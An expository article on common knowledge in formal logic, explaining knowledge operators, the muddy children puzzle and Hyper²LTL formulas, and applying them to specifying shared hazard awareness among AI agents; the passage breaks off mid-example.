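# Common knowledge as a hyperproperty: specifying shared awareness and agreement among AI agents

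## What does it mean for a group to have common knowledge?

A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the concept to explain how people or machines coordinate. Common knowledge is stronger than mutual knowledge, which requires only that each member know the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may arrive knowing this but assume that nobody else does. Once a student says aloud that the instructor will be late again, each of them also knows that the others know, and knows that the others know that too.

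David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if each knows what behaviour to expect of the others. The sociologist Morris Friedell first gave common knowledge a mathematical form in a 1967 report, and the philosopher David Lewis published the first full analysis in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, people follow a convention only if their preference for following it is common knowledge among them. If two people make matching choices because each thinks the other is an automaton, they have coordinated without a convention. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because his analysis concerned what people have reason to believe, and such beliefs can be false. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge using sets of possible states of the world, and economists adopted this definition. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge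 in a Distributed Environment*, applied the concept to networks of computers, and the definitions below mostly follow theirs.

### Agents, runs and knowledge

In this literature, an agent is any component of a system that observes part of what happens and acts on it, such as a person, a robot or a program. A run is one complete possible execution of the system, and its trace is the sequence of facts true at each step. Halpern and Moses identify a system with the set of all its possible runs. If messages can go missing, the set contains runs in which they do, and if all clocks agree, it contains no run in which two clocks differ.

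Each agent sees only its own part of a run. Two runs are indistinguishable to an agent at a given moment if the agent has observed the same things in both up to that moment. An agent then knows a fact when the fact holds in every run that the agent cannot tell from the actual one. The usual notation is K with a subscript for the agent, so that K₁ p means "agent 1 knows p". (Strictly, Halpern and Moses compare pairs of a run and a time, because an agent without a clock may not know how late it is. Where all agents move in step and forget nothing, it is enough to compare runs at the same step.)

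*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the definition with a card game. Two players each take one of three cards, A, B and C, and look only at their own. The third card stays face down. Suppose player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 cannot tell this deal from the one in which player 2 holds C. Player 1 knows that player 2 lacks A, because that is true in both deals, but does not know that player 2 holds B, because that is true in only one.

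An account of what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge must include some deals that player 1 can rule out. Player 1 sees the A and so knows that the deal "B to player 1, C to player 2" has not occurred. But as far as player 1 knows, player 2 could hold C, and would then consider that deal possible.

Under this definition, whatever an agent knows is true, because the agent can never exclude the actual run. An agent also always knows whether it knows something. Less plausibly, it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however hard the derivation, a property called logical omniscience. Fagin and colleagues describe this kind of knowledge as external, meaning that a designer or analyst ascribes it to the agent, which need not compute anything or be able to answer questions about it.

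The definition also depends on what counts as the agent's view. Using the complete history of its observations assumes perfect recall, meaning that the agent never forgets anything it has observed. Halpern and Moses also consider a view consisting only of the agent's current internal state. Under this view, an agent that can reach the same state through two different histories can forget which one happened, and so knows less.

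### From distributed knowledge to common knowledge

Saying that a group "knows" a fact can mean several things, which Halpern and Moses arrange in a hierarchy. For each level, the table gives an example from the card game of a fact that reaches that level and no higher.

| Level | Meaning | Example when player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B |
|---|---|---|
| D, distributed knowledge | Someone who pooled everything the members know would know the fact | Card C lies face down |
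| S, someone knows | At least one member knows the fact | Player 1 holds A |
| E, everyone knows | Each member knows the fact | Player 2 does not hold A |
| E², the case k = 2 of E^k | Everyone knows that everyone knows the fact | The deal is not "B to player 1, A to player 2" |
| C, common knowledge | E^k holds for every k, without limit | The players hold different cards |

In the third row, player 2 holds B and player 1 holds the only A, so both know that player 2 does not hold A. But as far as player 2 knows, player 1 could hold C, and then player 1 could not rule out that player 2 holds A. So player 2 does not know that player 1 knows this, and E² fails.

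Written out, the definition of common knowledge is an infinite conjunction:

C p = E p and E² p and E³ p and so on.

Each level in the table implies the ones above it, but whether the levels differ depends on the system. If several processors share one memory and know only what it holds, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge, so the levels are all equivalent. If each has its own memory and they communicate over a network, every level is distinct. Halpern and Moses add that for any two neighbouring levels, a group can perform some task with the stronger one that it can't perform with the weaker.

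### The muddy children

The standard demonstration of common knowledge is the muddy children puzzle, which researchers still use to test software. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024), for example, applies a monitoring tool to versions with more and more children. The puzzle needs only two children to illustrate the idea.

Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks them repeatedly whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. The first time both say no, and the second time both say yes.

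The puzzle lies in the father's statement. Alice could already see mud on Bob, and Bob could see it on Alice, so he told them something both of them knew. Yet without it they would go on answering no for ever. There are four possible situations:

| Situation | At least one is muddy | Alice cannot tell it from | Bob cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both muddy (actual) | True | Only Bob muddy | Only Alice muddy |
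| Only Alice muddy | True | Neither muddy | Both muddy |
| Only Bob muddy | True | Both muddy | Neither muddy |
| Neither muddy | False | Only Alice muddy | Only Bob muddy |

We write m for "at least one is muddy". Before the father speaks, Alice considers two situations possible, "both muddy" and "only Bob muddy". Since m is true in both, she knows m. Bob knows m by the same reasoning, so E m holds.

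For E² m to hold, Alice would have to know that Bob knows m. But she considers it possible that only Bob is muddy. In that case Bob would see Alice's clean forehead, could not rule out that neither of them is muddy, and so would not know m. Alice therefore does not know that Bob knows m, and E² m fails.

The father's announcement, made in front of both children, rules out "neither muddy". Three situations remain and m is true in all of them, so no chain of "Alice thinks that Bob might think" can lead to a situation in which m is false. This makes m common knowledge. The children can now learn from the first round of answers. If only Bob were muddy, he would have seen that Alice was clean and said yes. His no therefore rules out "only Bob muddy", and Alice's no rules out "only Alice muddy". Only "both muddy" is left, so both say yes to the second question.

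With k muddy children in a larger group, E^(k−1) m holds before the father speaks, but E^k m does not. The muddy children need E^k m to work out the answer, which they give at the kth question. Ten muddy children therefore start with nine levels of "everyone knows", one too few to work out the answer.

How the children learn the fact matters as much as the fact itself. If the father takes each child aside, unnoticed by the other, and tells them the same thing, Alice still considers it possible that Bob alone is muddy and has heard nothing, so what the father told her doesn't help her solve the puzzle. Fagin and colleagues add a variant in which each child has secretly planted a microphone on the other. Alice overhears the father telling Bob, and Bob overhears him telling Alice, so each knows that the other knows, and E² m holds. For two children, that is enough to solve the puzzle. But m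 is still not common knowledge, because Alice doesn't know that Bob overheard the father telling her. She therefore can't be sure that Bob knows that she knows, so E³ m fails.

The solution also assumes, without saying so, that both children can see and hear, reason correctly and tell the truth, and that each knows this about the other. An announcement creates new common knowledge only in a group that already has a good deal of it. With three muddy children, for example, if Alice thinks Bob might think that Charlie missed the announcement, she cannot answer yes to the third question, even if Charlie did hear it.

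### Common knowledge as a fixpoint

An infinite list of conditions is an awkward definition because no finite agent could work through them one by one, and the children in the puzzle plainly do not. Lewis's answer was that common knowledge arises from a public basis, a state of affairs from which everyone learns both the fact and that the others have learned it from the same basis. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed in 1977 to use this circularity as the definition, and Jon Barwise made the proposal precise in 1988.

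In the notation of Halpern and Moses, C p is the greatest fixpoint of the equation

X = E(p and X).

A fixpoint is a solution, something that can replace X on both sides. Here, it means the group is in a state X in which everyone knows that p is true and that the group is in state X. After the father speaks, the children know that someone is muddy and that they have all just heard so. This gives them every level of knowledge at once, rather than one by one. They know p, they know that they are in a state where everyone knows p, and so on.

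The definition uses the greatest fixpoint because the equation has many solutions. For example, an X that never holds is a solution, because nobody can then know that it holds, so both sides of the equation are false. The greatest fixpoint is the solution that holds wherever any other solution does. One way to find it is to assume that X holds everywhere, then repeatedly remove the situations where the equation fails until nothing changes.

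Before the father speaks, that procedure starts with all four situations. The first pass keeps those in which both children know m, which leaves only "both muddy". The second pass keeps those in which both children also know that their situation survived the first. In "both muddy", Alice considers "only Bob muddy" possible, and the first pass removed it. So no situation remains, and m is not common knowledge in any of the four. After the announcement, the procedure starts with three situations. The first pass keeps all three, so the procedure stops, and m is common knowledge in each.

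Barwise held that the fixpoint definition is the more general of the two. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two are equivalent when knowledge is defined by indistinguishable runs, as it is here, so either definition works.

Aumann's definition is the third equivalent one and the easiest to picture. We start with the actual run and add every run that some agent cannot tell from it. We then add every run that some agent, possibly a different one, cannot tell from one of those, and continue until there is nothing left to add. The result is the common-knowledge set, the smallest set that contains the actual run and every run linked to it by such a chain. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true throughout this set. The set is the *smallest* of its kind even though the formula is a *greatest* fixpoint, because we build the set by adding runs and reach the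 fixpoint by removing situations. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) expresses this construction as a logical formula about sets of runs.

Aumann used the definition to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates for some event are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal, even if their private information differs. In the proof, person 1's information divides the common-knowledge set into cells. If it is common knowledge that person 1's estimate is q₁, then the event has probability q₁ within every cell, and therefore within the whole set. The same argument with person 2's cells shows that the event has probability q₂ within the same set, so q₁ = q₂.

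Mutual knowledge of the estimates does not guarantee agreement. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Person 1 learns whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and person 2 learns whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. The event is "a or d", and the true state is a. Person 1's estimate is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. But person 2 cannot rule out c, and in state c person 1 could not rule out d, where person 2 would be certain of the event. Person 2 therefore does not know that person 1 knows person 2's estimate, so that estimate is not common knowledge and the theorem does not apply.

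### Facts that change over time

Unlike the card game and Aumann's four states, a system of agents changes over time, as alarms sound, valves close and messages arrive. Computer scientists describe such sequences of events with linear temporal logic (LTL). Its four main operators describe what holds along a single run of the system. For example, in one run of a chemical plant, an alarm is on at steps 0 and 1 and turns off at step 2 as a valve closes, and the valve stays closed from then on.

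- **Next (○).** ○p holds if p is true at the following step. At step 0, ○alarm is true, because the alarm is still on at step 1.
- **Until (U).** p U q holds if q becomes true at some step, now or later, and p is true at every step before that. At step 0, alarm U closed is true. It would be false if the valve never closed, even with the alarm on for ever.
- **Eventually (◇).** ◇p holds if p is true now or at some later step. At step 0, ◇closed is true.
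- **Always (□).** □p holds if p is true now and at every later step. □closed is false at step 0 and true from step 2 onward.

The last two operators are abbreviations. Beutner and colleagues define ◇p as "true U p" and □p as "not ◇ not p", so next and until are enough to define the rest.

Adding K, E and C to these operators gives an epistemic temporal logic, in which the order of the operators matters. ◇K₁ leak means that agent 1 will at some point know of a leak. K₁ ◇leak means that agent 1 already knows that there is a leak now or will be one later. A trace of a single run is enough to evaluate an LTL formula on that run, but whether an agent knows something depends on other runs that did not happen but that the agent cannot rule out.

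Suppose three AI agents run the plant. One controls the valves, one schedules deliveries and one sends out repair crews. A sensor detects a gas leak, and the plant's software alerts each agent in a separate message. All three alerts arrive, and no false alert is possible, so each agent knows of the leak and E leak holds. The valve agent can safely shut a line only if the scheduler has stopped deliveries to it, and the scheduler will stop them only if it expects the line to shut. The logs record three alerts sent and three received. But we can't tell from them whether the valve agent can exclude a run in which the scheduler's alert never came, or whether the scheduler can exclude a run in which the valve agent is unsure if that alert came. So the logs are not enough to establish whether the three agents share awareness of the leak.

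## How can common knowledge be written as a condition on a set of runs?

Whether the plant's three agents share awareness of the leak depends on runs that did not happen as well as the one that did. A specification of shared awareness must therefore be a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the plant's whole set of possible runs. The best-known logic for hyperproperties can express what a single agent knows, but common knowledge needs a stronger logic, whose formulas can refer to sets of runs.

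### Hyperproperties

An ordinary requirement, or trace property, divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A system meets it if all its runs have acceptable traces. "A repair crew arrives within an hour of every alarm" is a trace property, because we can check each run separately. "The average response time over all runs is under an hour" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs.

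Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term hyperproperty in 2008 for requirements that relate several runs, according to Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics*, give the formal definitions. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system meets it if the system's traces all belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system meets it if the system's complete set of traces is one of them. (Two runs with the same trace count as one here.)

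Knowledge is a hyperproperty even in very small systems. Suppose agent 1 observes only the alarm, and the plant has some or all of these possible runs:

| Run | Leak | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detected leak | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet day | No | No |
| False alarm | No | Yes |

No trace property can express the requirement that agent 1 knows of a leak whenever there is one. A plant whose only possible runs are "detected leak" and "quiet day" meets the requirement. If "false alarm" is also possible, the plant fails, because agent 1 hears the same alarm with and without a leak. A trace property could reject this plant only by rejecting one of its three runs. But a plant with just one possible run meets the requirement whichever of the three it is, so the trace property would have to accept all three runs, and therefore the plant that fails.

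### One agent's knowledge in HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL as a single language for requirements of this kind. While an LTL formula describes one run, a HyperLTL formula starts with the quantifiers ∀π ("for every run π") and ∃π ("for some run π"), which pick out several runs of the system, and then uses an LTL formula to compare them. Each fact is labeled with a run, so leak(π) means that there is a leak on run π at the current step.

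Clarkson and colleagues designed the logic for computer security. One of their examples is observational determinism, which we can write as follows, with → for "implies" and ↔ for "exactly when":

∀π. ∀π′. (input(π) ↔ input(π′)) → □(output(π) ↔ output(π′))

Here "input" and "output" refer only to the public parts. The formula means that any two runs with the same public input at the start have the same public output at every step. A program that copies a secret into its public output violates the formula, because two runs with the same public input can have different secrets and therefore different public outputs.

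Security policies like this one limit what an observer can learn. The same method can express what an agent does know. We first need a formula for "agent 1 cannot tell π from π′". If agent 1 observes only the alarm, this is □(alarm(π) ↔ alarm(π′)), which we shorten to π ~₁ π′. An agent that observes more facts needs one such comparison for each. The requirement on agent 1 is then:

∀π. ∀π′. ◇leak(π) → (π ~₁ π′ → ◇leak(π′))

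This means that for all runs π and π′, if a leak occurs on π and agent 1 cannot tell π from π′, then a leak also occurs on π′. Every violation is a pair of runs. In the plant with false alarms, the pair is "detected leak" as π and "false alarm" as π′.

Beutner and colleagues write ∃π. ∀π′. π ~₁ π′ → φ(π′) to state only that agent 1 knows a fact φ on some run. The formula for ignorance, ∀π. ∃π′. π ~₁ π′ and not φ(π′), swaps the quantifiers. It means that every run looks the same to agent 1 as some run on which φ is false, so agent 1 never knows φ.

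These formulas compare whole runs, so they base an agent's knowledge on everything it will ever observe, but an agent in the middle of a run has only its observations so far. To express what agent 1 knows at the fifth step, we can compare only the first five steps of each run. It is harder to express that agent 1 will know of the leak at *some* step, without fixing which. With the K operator, we can write this as ◇K₁ leak.

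### How HyperLTL compares with the K operator

HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic overlap in what they can express, but each can express properties that the other cannot. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) shows that some formula of LTL with the knowledge operator K cannot be expressed even in HyperCTL*, which extends HyperLTL by also allowing run quantifiers after temporal operators. It also shows that LTL with K cannot express some HyperLTL formula.

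The formula with K is ○◇K₁(not alarm), where agent 1 observes only a clock. The agent can never rule out any run, so it knows at a given step that the alarm is off only if the alarm is off at that step on every run. The formula therefore means that there is a single step after the start at which the alarm is off on every run.

To require a single step at which every run is quiet, we would need to choose the step before quantifying over runs. HyperLTL puts the run quantifiers first, so ∀π. ○◇(not alarm(π)) allows each run to have its own quiet step. HyperCTL* allows ◇ before ∀π, but a quantifier in that position covers only runs that branch off from the current one at that step, not those that split off earlier.

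The HyperLTL formula that LTL with K cannot express compares two runs step by step:

∃π. ∃π′. alarm(π) U (alarm(π) and not alarm(π′) and ○□(alarm(π) ↔ alarm(π′)))

The condition requires two runs, π and π′, that differ at some step, where the alarm is on in π and off in π′, and agree about the alarm at every later step. The alarm must also be on in π at every step before the difference. K cannot express this because, to check K₁ φ, we go to each run that agent 1 cannot rule out and check φ there, with no way to refer back to the original run.

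To prove each half of the result, Bozzelli and colleagues chose a formula in one logic and built an infinite sequence of pairs of systems. The formula is true in one system of each pair and false in the other. But any formula of the other logic has the same truth value in both systems of at least one pair, so it can't be equivalent to the chosen formula.

This seems to contradict Clarkson and colleagues, who proved that HyperLTL can express everything in LTL with K. Bozzelli and colleagues explain that the earlier proof relies on a more permissive version of HyperLTL, in which formulas may include extra facts that the system does not define. These facts can be true or false at any step of a quantified run. An extra fact can therefore mark a moment in time, which makes it possible to express "agent 1 cannot tell the runs apart up to the marker". Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) had used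 the same technique in an earlier version of HyperCTL*. It amounts to quantifying over facts as well as runs, and Finkbeiner confirms that HyperLTL with this addition can express everything in LTL with K.

Bozzelli and colleagues' own solution is to let formulas refer to the past. They add operators that look back along a run, including □⁻, "at every step up to now". They also add a quantifier, ∀ᴳ, that covers every run of the system at the current step, including those that branched off earlier. K₁ φ on run π then becomes:

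∀ᴳπ′. □⁻(alarm(π) ↔ alarm(π′)) → φ(π′)

This is the usual definition of knowledge, written as a formula. The extended logic can express everything that either of the other two can. It can also express distributed knowledge, for which π′ must match π in what *every* member of the group has observed so far.

### Why a fixed number of runs is not enough

For "everyone knows", a run matters if at least one agent cannot tell it from the actual one. We write π ~ π′ when this is so, and call it a link between the two runs. With two agents, π ~ π′ is short for "π ~₁ π′ or π ~₂ π′". E φ holds on run π if:

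∀π₁. π ~ π₁ → φ(π₁)

For E² φ, we follow two links:

∀π₁. ∀π₂. (π ~ π₁ and π₁ ~ π₂) → φ(π₂)

Each further level of "everyone knows" adds a link, so the formula must quantify over one more run. HyperLTL can express E^k φ in this way for any particular k, but common knowledge requires E^k φ for every k. A formula that follows 10 links would wrongly accept a system in which the nearest run without φ is 11 links away. A longer formula could reject that system, but it would wrongly accept another in which the nearest such run is even farther away.

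This does not yet prove that HyperLTL cannot express common knowledge, because a cleverer formula might avoid following the links one by one. The proof instead uses decidability, which here means that an algorithm can always work out whether a finite system meets a given formula. In *Second-Order Hyperproperties and Common Knowledge*, Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues state that no decidable logic that quantifies only over individual runs can express common knowledge. They rely on a 1999 paper by Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov, who showed that LTL with C is undecidable when agents have perfect recall. HyperLTL is decidable, so if we could mechanically translate C into HyperLTL, we could use HyperLTL's algorithm to check formulas with C. Since no algorithm can do that, no such translation exists.

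Past operators and quantification over facts let HyperLTL express knowledge (K), but Beutner and colleagues note that neither is enough to express common knowledge (C).

### The formula for common knowledge

Beutner and colleagues' solution is Hyper²LTL, which adds quantifiers over sets of runs. Logicians call quantifiers over individual objects first-order and quantifiers over sets of them second-order, hence the "²" in the name and the term "second-order hyperproperty". The formula for "φ is common knowledge on run π" is:

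∃X. π ∈ X and (∀π′ ∈ X. ∀π″. π′ ~ π″ → π″ ∈ X) and (∀π′ ∈ X. φ(π′))

It is true if there is a set of runs X that meets three conditions:

1. X contains the run π.
2. X is closed under every agent's indistinguishability. If π′ is in X and some agent cannot tell π′ from π″, then π″ is in X as well.
3. φ holds on every run in X.

We need all three conditions. Without the first, X could be empty, and the other two would hold for any φ. Without the second, X could contain only π, and every φ true on π would count as common knowledge. Without the third, the set of all runs would satisfy the other two for any φ.

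In the muddy children puzzle with two children, for example, φ is "at least one of you is muddy". Before the father announces φ, closure requires X to include the situation where neither child is muddy. φ is false there, so no set can meet all three conditions. After the announcement, the three remaining situations form a suitable X.

The closure condition concerns a single link, but it applies to every run in X, including runs that are in X only because of an earlier link. A short formula can therefore cover chains of any length without specifying that length.

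### Why the formula matches the definition

Common knowledge of φ means that E^k φ holds for every k. To show that the formula is equivalent to this definition, we first express E^k in terms of links.

E φ holds on π if φ holds on every run one link away. E² φ holds on π if E φ holds on every run one link away, which means that φ holds on every run two links away. In general, E^k φ holds on π exactly when φ holds on every run that we can reach from π in k links. These include the runs that we can reach in fewer links, because every run is indistinguishable from itself and so is linked to itself. C φ therefore holds on π exactly when φ holds on every run that we can reach from π in any number of links.

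Now suppose some set X meets the three conditions. Since X contains π and is closed, it contains every run one link from π, every run one link from those, and so on. X therefore contains every run reachable from π. Since φ holds throughout X, it holds on all of these runs, and C φ is true.

For the other direction, suppose that C φ is true on π. Let X be the common-knowledge set, which consists of all the runs that we can reach from π. X meets all three conditions. It contains π. It is closed, because if we can reach π′ and some agent cannot tell π′ from π″, then one more link takes us to π″. Finally, φ holds on every run in X because C φ is true on π.

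### Why the smallest closed set is enough

Several sets may meet the conditions. The largest consists of all runs on which φ is common knowledge and corresponds to the greatest fixpoint in Halpern and Moses' definition. The smallest is the common-knowledge set of π.

We can check whether φ is common knowledge by looking only at the smallest closed set that contains π. If φ holds throughout this set, the set is a suitable X. If φ fails somewhere in it, no suitable X exists, because every closed set that contains π also contains the smallest one.

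There is always exactly one smallest closed set containing π. It is the intersection of all the closed sets that contain π. The intersection is itself closed, because if a run belongs to all of these sets, so does every run linked to it. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* derives the same conclusion from the Knaster–Tarski fixpoint theorem. The theorem applies because the rule for adding runs is monotone, meaning that a larger starting set never leads to a smaller result.

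Beutner and colleagues built this idea into a restricted version of their logic, where a formula refers to a smallest or largest set that meets a stated condition instead of using "there is a set X". Some conditions have more than one smallest solution. For example, if X only has to contain some run with a false alarm, each such run forms a smallest set by itself. The fixpoint fragment avoids this by allowing only rules of the form "if these runs stand in this relation, add this run to X", which determine a unique smallest set. Common knowledge needs two rules: add π, and add any run that some agent cannot tell from a run already in X.

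The fragment lets us build X from its rules instead of searching for it among all possible sets of runs. A system with 20 runs has over a million such sets. With infinitely many runs, building X may never end, and the fragment is still undecidable, but software can work with approximations to X.

The fragment can also express that φ is *not* common knowledge. With X as the smallest closed set, ∃π′ ∈ X. not φ(π′) means that some chain of "agent 1 thinks that agent 2 might think" leads to a run where φ fails. If X could be any closed set, this formula would be true whenever φ failed on any run of the system, because we could choose X to be the set of all runs.

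Other hyperproperties need the same kind of set but a different rule. For instance, the rule can add every run made by taking a run already in X and swapping two neighbouring actions whose order makes no difference. X then contains all the equivalent orderings of the same actions.

### A worked example with two agents

Beutner and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small system, adapted from van der Meyden. At each step exactly one of the facts a, b, c and d is true. A run starts with one or more steps of a. It may then have a single step of b, followed by any number of steps of c, and then stays at d forever. Agent 1 observes a and d, so it cannot tell b from c. Agent 2 observes c and d, so it cannot tell a from b.

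The starting run is a^n d^ω, which means n steps of a followed by d forever. We take n = 3. Both agents observe d, so the chain can include only the five runs in which d also begins at the fourth step. In the table, a dash marks a step at which the agent observes nothing.

| Run | What agent 1 observes | What agent 2 observes |
|---|---|---|
| a a a d … | a a a d … | – – – d … |
| a a b d … | a a – d … | – – – d … |
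| a a c d … | a a – d … | – – c d … |
| a b c d … | a – – d … | – – c d … |
| a c c d … | a – – d … | – c c d … |

We build X from the top of the table down:

1. X starts with aaad^ω.
2. Agent 2 observes the same things in aaad^ω and aabd^ω, so we add aabd^ω.
3. Agent 1 observes the same things in aabd^ω and aacd^ω, so we add aacd^ω.
4. Agent 2 observes the same things in aacd^ω and abcd^ω, so we add abcd^ω.
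5. Agent 1 observes the same things in abcd^ω and accd^ω, so we add accd^ω.

Agent 2 can tell accd^ω from all the other runs, and agent 1 can confuse it only with abcd^ω, which is already in X, so X is complete.

The fact "a at the first step" is true on all five runs in the table, so it is common knowledge on aaad^ω. The fact "a at the second step" is true on the first three runs but false on abcd^ω and accd^ω, so it is not common knowledge on aaad^ω.

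Every run within two links of aaad^ω has a at the second step, so in aaad^ω everyone knows this fact, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. The third link leads to abcd^ω, where the fact is false, so E³ fails. Agent 2 thinks the run might be aabd^ω. In that run, agent 1 would think it might be aacd^ω, and in that one, agent 2 would think it might be abcd^ω.

The number of levels grows with n. Each pair of links replaces one more a with a c, so it takes 2n − 3 links to reach a run without a at the second step. With n = 100, the agents have 196 levels of "everyone knows" and still lack common knowledge. To detect this by following links, a HyperLTL formula would need 197 quantified runs in addition to the starting one. The Hyper²LTL formula that tests the fact on X stays the same size. (Beutner and colleagues' complete formula does grow with n, but only because it also has to describe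 the starting run.)

### Common knowledge at a particular moment

The worked example compares complete runs, so it shows what the agents could conclude from everything they will ever observe. At the second step of aaad^ω, agent 2 has observed two dashes. It would have observed the same if the run had started with a and then b, so it does not yet know that a is true at the second step. It finds out one step later, when it observes a third dash, because the third step must then be a or b, and neither can follow b. To express what is common knowledge at a given moment, we therefore compare runs only up to that moment.

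Beutner and colleagues use markers to show that the restricted version of Hyper²LTL can express every formula of LTL with K and C. For each K or C, the translation adds a sequence with a marker that is true at exactly one step, then builds a set of runs that are indistinguishable up to the marked step. A general translation may need infinitely many sets, one for each moment, but Beutner and colleagues say that practical examples usually need only one.

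*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* uses a finite-run version of the logic, Hyper²LTL_f, with operators for the past. It also allows quantifiers after temporal operators, so a formula can begin with "at some step" and then build the common-knowledge set for that step. The paper applies this logic to a sender, agent 1, and a receiver, agent 2. At each step the message is still being sent (s), delayed (d) or received (r). A delay lasts one step, after which the message is always received. Agent 1 observes only s, so it cannot tell d from r, and agent 2 observes only r, so it cannot tell s from d.

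If r is true at two steps in a row, agent 1 eventually knows that the message has arrived, because a delay would have ended by then. The arrival still does not become common knowledge. In runs of four steps, the chain is:

srrr ~₁ sdrr ~₂ ssrr ~₁ ssdr ~₂ sssr ~₁ sssd

In the last run the message has not arrived. Longer runs do not solve the problem, because they only make the chain longer.

### Common knowledge of a value

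So far, the formula has tested whether a fact holds on every run in X. We can also use X to test whether the group has common knowledge of a value, such as a colour, a number or a time, without specifying the value.

HyperLTL is enough to express what one agent knows. In their article on common knowledge, Beutner and colleagues describe five agents in a circle, each wearing a blue or black helmet. They can see every helmet except their own, and they know that at least one is blue. Each agent turns red when it knows the colour of its own helmet. To check that an agent called Suzy follows this rule, we check that her helmet has the same colour in every pair of runs that look the same to her until she turns red. The HyperLTL formula does not need to state which colour that is.

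For a group, we make the same comparison inside the common-knowledge set:

∀π₁ ∈ X. ∀π₂ ∈ X. value(π₁) ↔ value(π₂)

Beutner and colleagues tested this on the muddy children puzzle. In their version, X contains all the runs that are linked when we compare only the first m rounds, and the same children must be muddy in every run in X. They checked the formula for two, three and four children. In each case it failed when m was less than the number of children and held when m equalled it. That many rounds are necessary because all the children might be muddy.

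LTL with K and C can express this requirement for the puzzle. For a single yes-or-no fact p at a single moment, all runs in X agree on p exactly when "C p or C not p" is true. Whether a child is muddy does not change during the puzzle, so one such formula for each child is enough. Beutner and colleagues say that LTL with K and C cannot express this kind of requirement, because C can only test a formula on each run in the set separately, but that claim is too strong for the puzzle.

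The advantage of comparing runs directly is clearer when the value has no fixed list of possibilities. Suppose the plant's agents need common knowledge of when a line will shut, and it could shut at any future step. With C, the natural formula is "it is common knowledge that the line shuts at step 1, or it is common knowledge that it shuts at step 2", and so on without end. In Hyper²LTL, we can write:

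∀π₁ ∈ X. ∀π₂ ∈ X. □(shut(π₁) ↔ shut(π₂))

We can also ask for less precision. If a line stays shut once it has shut, replacing the last part with □(shut(π₁) → ○shut(π₂)) allows the shutting times in X to differ by at most one step. The agents then have common knowledge of the shutting time to within a step, even if none of them knows it exactly.

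## How would a specification state shared awareness of a hazard or of commitments?

We can state "the agents share awareness of the leak" precisely with the operator C or a common-knowledge set. An extended abstract in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI agents, unlike people, can use formal logic or communication protocols to spell out and check what is common knowledge among them. The specifications and examples below are constructed to illustrate what that could look like for agents like the three in the chemical plant.

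| Requirement on every run | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Once any agent detects a hazard, the hazard becomes common knowledge within d steps | □(detected → ○^d C hazard) |
| No agent takes part in an irreversible joint action until clearance is common knowledge | □(act → C clear) |
| While the agents carry out a plan, it is common knowledge that they all hold the same one | □(working → C same) |

Here ○^d means ○ applied d times. At a given step, "detected" is true if at least one agent detects a hazard, and "act" is true if at least one agent performs its part of the joint action.

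### Shared awareness of a hazard

With a set of runs in place of C, the hazard requirement becomes:

∀π. □(detected(π) → ○^d (∀π′ ∈ X. hazard(π′)))

X is the common-knowledge set of π, based on what the agents have observed up to the step that ○^d reaches.

The formula tests the agents' knowledge exactly d steps after the detection, although the requirement allows them to reach common knowledge sooner. This makes no difference if the agents have perfect recall and "hazard" means that a hazard *has occurred*, which stays true. Agents that forget nothing never lose the ability to tell two runs apart, so X never grows. Once the hazard is common knowledge, it therefore remains common knowledge. If "hazard" meant that gas is leaking *now*, the formula could fail because a repair crew had stopped the leak before the test.

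The requirement needs one more adjustment for runs that end. In the finite-run logic of *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*, ○φ is false at the last step for any φ, so a hazard detected fewer than d steps before the end would violate the requirement whatever the agents knew. We can avoid this by applying the requirement only to hazards detected at least d steps before the end.

We also have to choose a fact that the agents can know. If their only evidence of a leak is an alarm that may be false, no amount of communication can make the leak common knowledge. The specification should instead require that the *alarm* become common knowledge.

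### An alert that may go missing

Suppose there are two agents, A and B. At step 0, A sees whether there is a hazard. If there is one, A sends B an alert, which either arrives at step 1 or goes missing. If the alert arrives, B sends a reply, which either arrives at step 2 or goes missing. The agents send no other messages, and A never sends a false alert. The system has four possible runs:

| Run | What happens | What A has observed by step 2 | What B has observed by step 2 |
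|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | No hazard | No hazard | Nothing |
| r1 | Hazard, but the alert goes missing | Hazard, no reply | Nothing |
| r2 | Hazard and alert, but the reply goes missing | Hazard, no reply | Alert |
| r3 | Hazard, and both messages arrive | Hazard, reply | Alert |

B cannot tell r0 from r1, because no alert arrives in either. A cannot tell r1 from r2, because no reply arrives in either. B cannot tell r2 from r3, because it never learns whether its reply arrived. The four runs therefore form a chain:

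r0 ~B r1 ~A r2 ~B r3

Suppose that r3 is the actual run and that d = 2, so we test the agents' knowledge at step 2. As before, we check E^k by following k links, this time from r3:

1. With one link we can reach r2 and r3. Both contain a hazard, so E hazard holds.
2. With two links we can also reach r1. It contains a hazard too, so E² hazard holds.
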